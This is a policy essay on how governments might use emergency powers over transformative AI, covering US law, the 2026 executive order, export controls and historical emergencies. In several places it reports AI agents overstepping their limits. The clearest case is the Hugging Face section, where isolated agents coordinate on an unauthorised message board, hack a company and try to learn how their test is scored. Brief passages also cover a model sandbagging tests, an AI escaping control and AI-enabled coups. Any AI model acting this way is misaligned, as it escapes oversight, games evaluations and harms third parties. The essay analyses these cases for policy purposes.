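Transformative AI might also arrive gradually, without any event that would prompt an emergency declaration. The White House has also made it harder to name the technology clearly. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities, which Sanders wants to ban. Because the government now uses the word for ordinary chatbots too, it will need another term for AI that surpasses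 humans.

A government is more likely to respond to a particular event than to the arrival of transformative AI itself. Different laws would apply to an attack, a rival's lead and an economic shock.

### An attack or a loss of control

If a foreign government used AI to shut down part of the American power grid, the president could declare a national emergency the same day, without anyone's approval, and use IEEPA to freeze the attackers' assets and block dealings with their suppliers. Under a 1934 communications law, if he proclaimed a state or threat of war, he could also take over or close facilities for wire communication, although it is unclear how far this covers a modern data centre. A 2021 law lets the secretary of homeland security declare a "significant incident" after a cyberattack. That declaration releases money and technical help but gives the government no control over AI companies.

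Now suppose an American company's model causes the same blackout without being told to. IEEPA fits this case badly because it requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials would probably call the company first, and it would have strong reasons to switch the model off. If it refused, the president might have to rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority to act. The AI Kill Switch Act is now before Congress. If Congress voted down a power to shut models off and a president used it anyway, he would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

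British law depends less on where the threat comes from. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting communications or supplies of energy or money. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case.

### A rival's lead

President Joe Biden declared a national emergency in August 2023, partly over a rival's progress in AI. He found that "countries of concern", in practice China, were developing advanced chips, quantum computers and AI in ways that threatened national security, and he used IEEPA to restrict American investment there. He made the declaration alone, and it attracted little public attention. Congress wrote similar rules into an ordinary defence law in December 2025.

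IEEPA let Biden control American investment abroad, but it would not let a president tell American companies how to build AI. A president would turn to the DPA for that, which requires no emergency declaration. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the programme the highest priority rating for supplies. Congress would have to fund such a project, but a handful of officials would run it in secret if it resembled the original Manhattan Project.

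*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse than several, largely because it would concentrate so much power. That concern applies whether or not a president declares an emergency first.

A race also gives a government reason to hurry. Rozenshtein suggests that competition with China could become a permanent emergency that justifies deploying AI quickly, with officials arguing that the country cannot risk congressional delays or transparency. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." If officials see falling behind as the emergency, they will probably use their powers to remove limits on AI companies, as Trump did with environmental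 reviews for power plants.

### Economic disruption

An American president has few emergency powers that would help people who lose their jobs to AI. Roosevelt used an old law on gold and currency to close the banks in 1933, but no comparable law lets a president forbid layoffs or pay wages without money from Congress. When Richard Nixon froze wages and prices for ninety days in 1971, he used a power that Congress had granted a year earlier. An economic emergency would therefore probably begin with frightened legislators granting the president broad powers.

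Other constitutions give the executive more power in an economic emergency. South Korea's lets the president issue economic orders with the force of law in a grave financial or economic crisis if there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The Assembly must then approve the orders. President Kim Young-sam used this power in August 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names, and his order stayed in force until a law replaced it in 1997. India's constitution provides for a "financial emergency", which no government has ever declared.

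The usual arguments for executive speed are weak here, because job losses would probably spread over years, leaving a legislature plenty of time to meet. But voters may be impatient. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres in July 2026, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Дональд Трамп объявил о создании «Сил искусственного интеллекта»* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a backlash against AI-driven disruption could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

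### An emergency that never ends

In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein made the fullest case that AI will expand emergency powers. He thinks the main limit on those powers has been that emergencies were rare and eventually ended, since courts usually deferred to the president while they lasted. He believes AI removes this limit because it helps attackers more than defenders. Foreign enemies can use it to find weak points and automate attacks on a previously impossible scale, so the threat stays high and there is always a justification for keeping the powers.

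He describes how this might happen:

1. A foreign adversary uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, the financial system or water treatment.
2. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA, the DPA and his inherent constitutional authority.
3. AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions, and the government checks compliance across critical infrastructure.
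4. The immediate crisis passes, perhaps in 48 hours.
5. The surveillance stays on, and the next emergency adds to it.

Rozenshtein thinks the American system would allow this because the president would finish acting before Congress could react, classification would hide the details, and judges tend to defer to claims of "national security" and "emergency". He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and help determine what counts as an emergency. The same office would then control the warning, the declaration and the response, which Rome deliberately kept separate.

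His history slightly overstates how readily past emergencies ended, since some, such as the one over Iran, have not ended on their own. Presidents have renewed these emergencies out of habit, but AI would give them a better reason because they could point to recent attacks. French governments had a similar reason to keep their terrorism powers after 2015.

Monitoring everyone's network traffic is also legally the weakest part of Rozenshtein's scenario. IEEPA exempts most personal communications, and the DPA lets the government ask companies for information, which is a much narrower power than reading what their customers write. The president would have to rely mainly on his constitutional powers, and a court might well rule against him. Four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court rejected the IEEPA tariffs that Rozenshtein had used as an example of presidential power. But that ruling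 took about a year, and in his scenario the system is running within hours, so a court would be deciding whether to dismantle something that officials already relied on.

The argument also depends on attackers keeping their advantage. AI can find software flaws for defenders to repair as well as for attackers to exploit, and the threat could fall if the repairs come first. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger. If defenders get ahead, a president would find it harder to say that the emergency continues, but would still have the power to decide whether it does.

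### Plans made before a crisis

The government may also do too much in an AI crisis because it has no plan. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that when a serious AI cyberattack comes, the country will have only what a White House under immense political pressure "can cook up in short order", which they called a recipe for overreach. They argued that blocking careful rules now means that rules will be written in a panic later.

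Several groups have done some planning for AI emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and co-authors, examines whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It also recommends ways to fill the gaps. China's cybersecurity standards committee has issued an emergency response guide for providers of generative AI services.

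Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are mainly concerned with AI systems that do AI research. They would set thresholds now for when this research becomes dangerous. If the research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that would have few downsides if the danger never came and would not create a regulator likely to be misused.

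*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. The proposals are directed at the president, which is understandable because he can act soonest. However, his successor can unilaterally change any measure he takes alone.

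These plans show that serious people expect AI emergencies, which is some evidence that governments will come to see such events as emergencies too. Whether a plan would restrain the executive depends on its contents. A rule about who must agree before the government shuts down a model would work like the hospital protocols that Stephen Holmes admired, but a list of the president's legal tools would mostly help him use them faster.

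### Sanders and his critics

Sanders wants Congress to act before there is an obvious catastrophe. He said that AI threatened jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and that it might escape human control. He also gave a list of recent events, which Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports:

- Air travel, banking and email had suffered major disruptions, and a classified communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) had been down for several days.
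- Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together.
- Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system.

Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) adds that Sanders thought such incidents could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure. The Australian case is the most worrying, because an AI system broke into a government's systems. The outages are much weaker evidence, since airlines and banks had computer failures long before AI, and neither account of the speech gives a reason to think AI caused these.

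In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January 2027. The bill would give the president no emergency powers, but it would still move power to the executive, since the regulator would decide when development could resume. However, Congress would have voted for that shift and could set the regulator's limits.

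The Cato Institute replied that Sanders had invoked no legal powers but that his framing could still do damage. It pointed out that people have feared thinking machines since at least the 1950s, and that in 2019 some thought GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release. It argued that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst, and that calling AI an emergency now could make people less willing to listen in a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack.

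The history of false alarms has become less persuasive, because GPT-2 could not break into computer systems and some newer models can. The warning about crying wolf is also weak, because presidents have declared emergencies for so many routine sanctions that one more speech would hardly make people take the term less seriously. Cato has a stronger argument that alarm can crowd out practical questions. Kevin Frazier, a colleague at Cato, has taken up one of these, which is how to limit the government's power if a president does declare an AI emergency.

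### After the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 came close to testing whether the United States would treat transformative AI as an emergency. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI's test was scored.

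No emergency declaration seems to have followed. In December, the Cato Institute was still describing an AI emergency as something that might be declared one day.

The president was still willing to declare emergencies. In late August he declared one over foreign-made equipment for the power grid, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Declares National Emergency to Protect Power Systems From Foreign Threats* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. He used IEEPA to ban equipment and software that might let someone access or disrupt the grid. That threat was foreign, as IEEPA requires, while the Hugging Face attack came from an American company's own test. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done, so there was little for a president to take over.

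Trump's politics probably mattered at least as much as the law. On 14 September, after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that he thought limits on AI would please only China. According to The Insider, he also promised to deal with harmful uses through the ordinary criminal and civil courts.

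Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Crowell & Moring notes that the one-page accord is voluntary and says only that turning its promises into law may make sense "over time".

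This is good evidence that the present administration does not want to declare an AI emergency, but weaker evidence that it never would. Trump answered the demand for guardrails by saying that he was the guardrail, and in the same post he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He objects to rules that would bind him and the companies, but he seems quite comfortable using his own power over the companies.

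The president's coalition is also divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who took the risks of frontier models seriously, and that Steve Bannon and more than sixty other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. An attack that killed people or emptied bank accounts would greatly strengthen their position, and it could change the president's mind as quickly as the Nice attack changed François Hollande's.

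### How the June order came about

While Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, a few offices were gaining influence over which models companies could release, without a declared emergency. This shift began with Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic announced in April 2026. The White House drafted an executive order on testing such models before release and invited the heads of AI companies to a signing on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air.

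According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. Sacks reportedly passed on the fear that voluntary testing would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Several departments had worked on the order, but his call was enough to stop it. Sacks had less power than Sanjay Gandhi, who gave officials orders himself, but both men changed what their governments did while holding no office.

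Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cites his general authority under the constitution and the laws rather than an emergency statute. Most of it directs agencies to improve their computer defences and work with companies to find and repair software flaws.

Section 3 gave officials sixty days to create a classified process for measuring how good a frontier model is at hacking, and to set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days (ninety in the draft) before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with the government. Just Security notes that the order doesn't give a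 purpose for the thirty days, though press reports suggest that officials would use them to look for vulnerabilities.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* read the order as an admission that the government had to do something, "no matter how timid". "Timid" is a fair description of the text, since Section 3 states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

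### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models became unavailable to everyone, presumably because a company cannot easily check each user's nationality. The worldwide outage lasted eighteen days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

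OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for the restricted release and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said he had planned to open the model to everyone. Twelve days later the administration approved a broad launch.

In the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that these events together amount to de facto licensing, though no single step does. He thinks the programme is voluntary "in name only", because a company that has just watched the government remove a competitor's best product is unlikely to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing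 regime.

The clause against licensing gives companies less protection than it seems to. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, so it does not restrict the Commerce Department's powers under export law. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing statutory powers. The government could therefore comply with the licensing clause and still keep a model off the market.

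Conner's case has limits. Anthropic's models came back and GPT-5.6 went on general sale within two weeks, so by July the government had delayed releases but had not permanently stopped any of these models. He also accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. A government can reasonably worry about a model that can break into important computer systems. He mainly objects that there are no published rules, no right of appeal and no vote in Congress. Under the present arrangement, he writes, the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

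### Who now decides

| Decision | Who makes or made it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials | The test is classified |
| The terms of the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary, the defence secretary through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through CISA, after consulting other offices | The June order, but not the framework itself |
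| Which partners get a model early | The company and the government together | No published rules for choosing them |
| Whether export controls apply to a model | The Commerce Department | The restriction, once it takes effect |
| What role the government should play in AI | The president, advised by the Super Intelligence Force | A report is due around 1 February 2027 |

Officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The hacking tests should stay secret, because a company could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which abilities officials fear most. But this hardly explains why the public cannot know who decides, how long a decision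 may take, or how a company can object.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). None of the four runs the Treasury, Commerce or Homeland Security, the civilian departments with the largest formal roles in the framework and the June export controls.

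The Force has 120 days to write its report, and so far its job is to coordinate and recommend, so it is not a war cabinet. According to STL.News, it will also consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents "using existing authorities", which include every emergency statute a president can already activate. This focus makes new legislation less likely to be its main recommendation. If there is a serious attack in 2027, these four and Wiles will probably be among the first people Trump consults, simply because the group exists.

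In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks this movement towards state control will continue under any government, because states have always taken charge of technology that could rival their own force. He sees authority over AI passing from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He writes that officials often take these steps hastily and then half reverse them, but "something usually sticks". Robert Higgs described the same pattern in wartime budgets.

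Events since June fit narrowing control better than the usual account of emergency power. Congress had never decided who may release a frontier model, so it lost no power that it had been using. The companies lost some of their freedom to a small number of officials. Because nobody declared an emergency, these officials' influence does not lapse after a year, and Congress has nothing to vote on under the National Emergencies Act. Conner wants Congress to give the president an explicit, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. This would formally be a new emergency power, but it would have more checks than the informal power the president has now.

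## What the historical cases share and where AI differs

The main historical emergencies differed most in who could end them:

| Emergency | Who declared it | Who used the powers | Size of the deciding group | Who could end it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, to 202 BC | The Senate and a consul | A dictator | One man with a set task | The dictator, under pressure from custom and the tribunes | He resigned when he had finished |
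| Germany, 1923–24 | President Ebert | The defence minister, then General von Seeckt | One man, whom Ebert could dismiss | Ebert, or a majority of the Reichstag | Ebert lifted it after about five months |
| Germany, 1930–32 | President Hindenburg | His chancellors | Hindenburg and a handful of advisers | The Reichstag, unless Hindenburg dissolved it | Hitler became chancellor |
| Germany, 1933–45 | Hindenburg, for Hitler's government | Hitler's cabinet, then Hitler | About a dozen ministers, later one man | The Reichstag, on paper | Germany lost the war |
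| Britain, 1939–54 | Parliament | Ministers and their officials | A War Cabinet of five to nine | Parliament | Governments gave up most of the powers within nine years of the war |
| India, 1975–77 | Indira Gandhi, through the president | Gandhi, her son Sanjay and the state governments | Gandhi and a few confidants | Gandhi's government, or Parliament by refusing approval | Gandhi lost an election that she had called |
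| France, 2015–17 | The cabinet, then Parliament | Police and local officials | The cabinet | Parliament, by refusing an extension | It expired once similar powers were in ordinary law |
| South Korea, 2024 | President Yoon | Yoon and his commanders | Yoon, his defence minister and a few others | A majority of the National Assembly | The Assembly voted against it, and Yoon gave way |
| United States, since 1979 (Iran) | President Carter | Every president since | The president alone | The president, or two-thirds of each chamber of Congress | Presidents have kept renewing it |

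### Why some emergencies ended

Emergency powers are clearly easier to end when the emergency itself ends on an identifiable date. A Roman dictator knew when he had won his war, and Germany's surrender removed Britain's reason for detaining fascists. But Britain kept identity cards for almost seven years after the war in Europe ended, and the American emergency over Iran has continued for more than four decades after the hostage crisis. When an emergency has clearly ended, opponents of the emergency measures have a good argument for ending them too, but they still need the power to do it.

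Rome also made sure that the man who used the emergency powers had not declared the emergency himself. Ebert did much the same in 1923. The roles were formally separate in 1933 too, but the separation gave no protection because Hindenburg did not want the powers back. Separating the roles protects a country only while whoever declared the emergency stays independent and is willing to end it.

A legislature that can meet and revoke the powers seems to matter more, as it did in South Korea. But the right to revoke them is a weak check if the president can dissolve the legislature, as in Weimar Germany, or veto its vote, as in the United States since *Chadha*. That right also did not help in India, where Gandhi's party controlled Parliament.

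Elections have a more mixed record of ending emergencies. Britain went ten years without a general election and still regained its freedoms. The United States has held regular elections since 1979, but the Iran emergency declared that year is still in force, and hardly any voters notice it. Germany's election of March 1933, held with thousands of Communists under arrest, did not end its emergency either. An election is most likely to end an emergency when voters feel its burden and the opposition is free to campaign, as in India in 1977.

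In most of the cases that ended well, somebody outside the ruling group could end the emergency and wanted to. Nine famous emergencies cannot prove a general rule, but there is broader evidence that legal limits have some effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that constitutional rules influence when governments declare emergencies. Their results suggest that constitutions constrain even governments that took power in military coups.

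### AI progress has no armistice

A war can end with a surrender, but no comparable event will mark the point when AI stops being dangerous. If a government declares an emergency over advanced AI in general, it can say that the emergency continues for as long as models keep improving.

American states met a milder version of this problem during the pandemic. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) says that emergency laws left the governor with all the substantive decisions and the legislature with a "binary on/off switch". This is tolerable for a two-week flood, but in a long crisis, legislators may want to keep some measures and drop others. In an AI emergency, they might want to keep the power to disconnect dangerous models but end the monitoring of everyone's network traffic.

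The comparison with war is a little unfair, because many past emergencies had no armistice either. Covid-19 faded gradually, but most governments had ended their emergencies by 2023. Many AI emergencies would also be specific incidents. If a model disrupts a power grid, the emergency can end once engineers have restored power and the company has shut the model off. An emergency over a stolen model is harder to end, because the thief can copy the model and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

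Much therefore depends on how a government defines the emergency. Lawmakers could require every declaration to name an incident and the condition that would end the emergency. Attacks might still come so often that one emergency runs into the next, as Rozenshtein worries, but each new declaration would need a new incident. France's government did not need one when it extended its emergency for a football championship.

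### Fewer soldiers and officials

All of these rulers depended on thousands of people to carry out their orders. In its guidelines for its Claude models, Anthropic calls this dependence a natural check, because a power grab fails when enough soldiers, officials and citizens refuse to take part. It warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which tension with a rival country leads an army to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. The robots will then obey an illegal order in some situations, which could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

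Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about civil servants. President Harry Truman joked that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks the difficulty of getting orders carried out has limited presidents more than the Constitution has, since nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely views, even on subjects he had never considered. In 2025 the Trump administration used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That was a clerical task, but Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could be used to look for disloyalty.

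With enough automation, a small group could govern without persuading anybody else, so control could narrow much further than it has before. Churchill's War Cabinet needed whole ministries, and even Sanjay Gandhi needed officials who would follow the orders he gave by telephone.

Officials were not a reliable check in the historical cases. Indian police made the arrests in 1975, and American soldiers removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. But refusal can decide the outcome, as the slow and reluctant soldiers in Seoul showed. Even obedient officials take time, leak plans and testify afterwards.

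A ruler might also find AI less obedient than he hoped. Forethought assumes that AI systems will be far more capable than those of 2025 and widely used in armies and governments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were capable, but nobody had told them to attack. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with such agents would have good reason to worry that they might act without orders.

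Developers could also train models to refuse to help with power grabs. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Yoon's order to drag people out of the Assembly would easily fail this test. The Reichstag Fire Decree and the postponement of India's election are harder cases, because the German president signed the decree under a valid article of the constitution and India's Parliament approved the postponement.

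Anthropic partly anticipates such cases in its guidelines, under which Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. But this means a model trained by a private company might refuse a lawful order in an emergency, which is close to what the Pentagon feared when it objected to Anthropic's contract limits.

Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, so a commander cannot be sure how many of ten thousand will follow an order. Ten thousand copies of one AI model will probably all respond the same way, so a government that forces the developer to retrain the model can change all of them at once. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would restore some of the uncertainty.

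### Whether an election could reverse an early lead

Voters removed Churchill in 1945 and Gandhi in 1977, and both gave up power. Forethought fears that a group with much better AI than everyone else might never have to give it up. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project could improve its systems faster than its rivals. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This rests on the very large assumption that AI becomes as efficient as the human brain per calculation. If it does, the group's leader could eventually replace even his closest allies, who in the past might have turned against him.

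An election could also take place on time and change very little. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which the government's AI sends each voter a different defence of the president. A worried parent in Ohio sees invented local crime figures, while the law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would not prevent this, because it does not restrict the government's own speech.

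However, the opposition would also have AI, and propaganda often fails. Gandhi's censors controlled the newspapers for much of the Emergency, but her party still lost 198 seats.

The lead itself might not last. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no credible reason to expect other laboratories to stay far behind Anthropic's Mythos model, and that similar hacking abilities will eventually reach models anyone can download. Events in 2026 support at least the first claim, since the government was asking OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The post warns that this spread lets smaller groups carry out serious attacks. If its argument is right, permanent rule by one group becomes less likely and sudden disruption more likely.

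Rivals can catch up only if the government lets them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether it could do this, especially without Congress or the courts. Of the emergency measures a president might take, blocking rival AI projects would probably be the hardest for voters to undo, because it could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

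### Power that already belongs to a few companies

In the historical cases, power mostly moved to the executive from parliaments, courts or local governments, whereas frontier AI starts under the control of private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a small number of technology companies already train these models, so the danger of concentrated power exists whether or not the government acts. Their chief executives are unelected, and most citizens have no say in what the companies build. If a government took over some of their decisions, those decisions could become subject to oversight by courts, legislators and voters for the first time. The precedents are a poor guide here because they are mainly warnings about taking power away from accountable institutions.

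Whether accountability widens depends on who in the government gets the power. In June 2026, some influence over model releases moved from company leaders to the director of the National Security Agency and a few other officials, under a framework the public could not read. Company leaders at least face competitors and can lose customers. A government that runs an AI project also loses some of its independence as a regulator, since it would be checking its own work. Forethought advises against a single central project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

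Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but proposes that Congress create a board of civilian technical experts to oversee it. One model is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members to that body, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may come from one party.

The AI project would need the approval of a supermajority of its board at several points:

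- before it begins to train a new model;
- after the main training, before it refines the model;
- before its own staff use the model, for example to speed up research;
- before it gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

The president could order a halt alone but would need others to agree before taking the project past these points. American emergency law, by contrast, makes an emergency easier to start than to end.

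However, the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe and would have no say in how the government used it. It could therefore approve a reliable model that a president then used to spy on his opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope.

### Testing the proposed limits

Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, so a governor might already be able to use them against an AI company. In a Cato Institute article, Kevin Frazier proposes four limits on how governors could respond to an AI emergency. He worries partly about public fear, citing a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. India's rule that the whole cabinet must decide in writing could be a fifth limit, at least for national governments.

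| Limit | A failure it would probably have prevented | A failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| An objective trigger, with findings from independent experts | South Korea in 2024, where judges later found no crisis that called for soldiers | The Reichstag Fire Decree, because the fire was real |
| The declaration lapses unless the legislature approves it within about 14 days | The border wall emergency of 2019, which majorities in both chambers opposed | India in 1975, where Gandhi's party controlled Parliament |
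| A fixed end date, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal | The use of British identity cards for years after the war without a new vote | Hitler's Enabling Act, which a one-party Reichstag renewed twice |
| Only powers that the law names for AI incidents | The spread of Article 48 from riots to taxes and wages | Detention without trial in Britain and India, which the law expressly allowed |
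| A written decision by the whole cabinet | Gandhi's use of an exception to keep her ministers uninformed | Sanjay Gandhi's role once the Emergency had begun |

Frazier's trigger would rule out a declaration based only on public anxiety or on a laboratory's own warning. The findings might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved, so the person seeking the powers would not also judge the danger. But experts could confirm that an attack happened without showing who was behind it or what the government needs to do. They may also need time; METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack the month after it happened. A governor would need a quick preliminary finding, and the declaration should lapse if the full investigation contradicts that finding.

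The 14-day vote is only as independent as the legislature. Where the executive's party has a majority, Ackerman's rising majorities or India's two-thirds rule would offer more protection. An AI attack could also keep legislators from meeting. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier 2024) examines provisions in state constitutions for keeping the government running after a catastrophe. Thirty-five states have such provisions from the Cold War, and legislatures have rarely used them.

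Requiring new evidence for each renewal would make it harder to continue an emergency out of habit. But it probably would not have ended France's emergency much sooner, and it does not apply once legislators copy the powers into permanent law.

The list of named powers would be the hardest part to write. Frazier would exclude the most sweeping tools, such as taking over private property. Yet if a company refused to shut down a dangerous model, the governor might need to take temporary control of its data centre. A narrow power to disconnect particular machines for a few days would be safer than a general power to seize property and more useful than no power.

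A cabinet rule for AI emergencies in the United States would involve more department heads in the decision, but the president could dismiss any who objected. Members of Hastings-Woodhouse's board might be more independent, although Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court has been moving towards letting presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

Frazier's limits would not stop someone like Sanjay Gandhi from giving the orders after a lawful declaration. To prevent that, the law would have to require an official to sign and record each order. A computer system can log every instruction, so automation might help with this if the people giving the orders cannot delete the log.

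### Do limits cost too much speed?

In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) argues against strict limits on those powers. He was general counsel of Pennsylvania, where voters cut the governor's powers in 2021, so he has seen such limits from the governor's side. He counts sixteen states, home to about 43 percent of the US population, that weakened their governors' powers after the pandemic.

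Schwab imagines a wildfire in Montana in late August. The governor's emergency declaration lasts 21 days, and as it runs out, firefighters have contained only 40 percent of the fire. The legislators are ranchers and small business owners with full-time jobs, and too few can get to the capital to vote on an extension. Forty states have part-time legislatures like this. Federal disaster aid also depends in practice on an active state declaration, so a state that misses the vote could lose money as well as legal powers. Schwab adds that legislators in these votes must choose whether "to approve or kill the entire legal framework" and have no chance to improve it.

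Schwab is right that a deadline is dangerous if the legislature cannot convene in time, but that is a reason to make it convene. He recommends automatic emergency sessions, fuller reporting and a way to change individual orders. Weiss proposes a fast-track procedure for approving a governor's measures, and Postell wants states to combine time limits with longer legislative sessions. With these changes, Frazier's 14-day deadline should be workable. The declaration would summon the legislature automatically, and members could keep the evacuation orders while rejecting a ban on public meetings.

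The disasters Schwab discusses are also hypothetical, and he leaves it to future research to test whether the new limits have slowed any real response. The limited evidence available, such as Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of disaster deaths, does not support giving the executive more freedom.

Frazier answers the objection by saying that none of his reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. This is true of the vote and the end date, which matter only later, but less true of the trigger and the list of named powers, which apply from the start and could delay the response if legislators wrote them badly.

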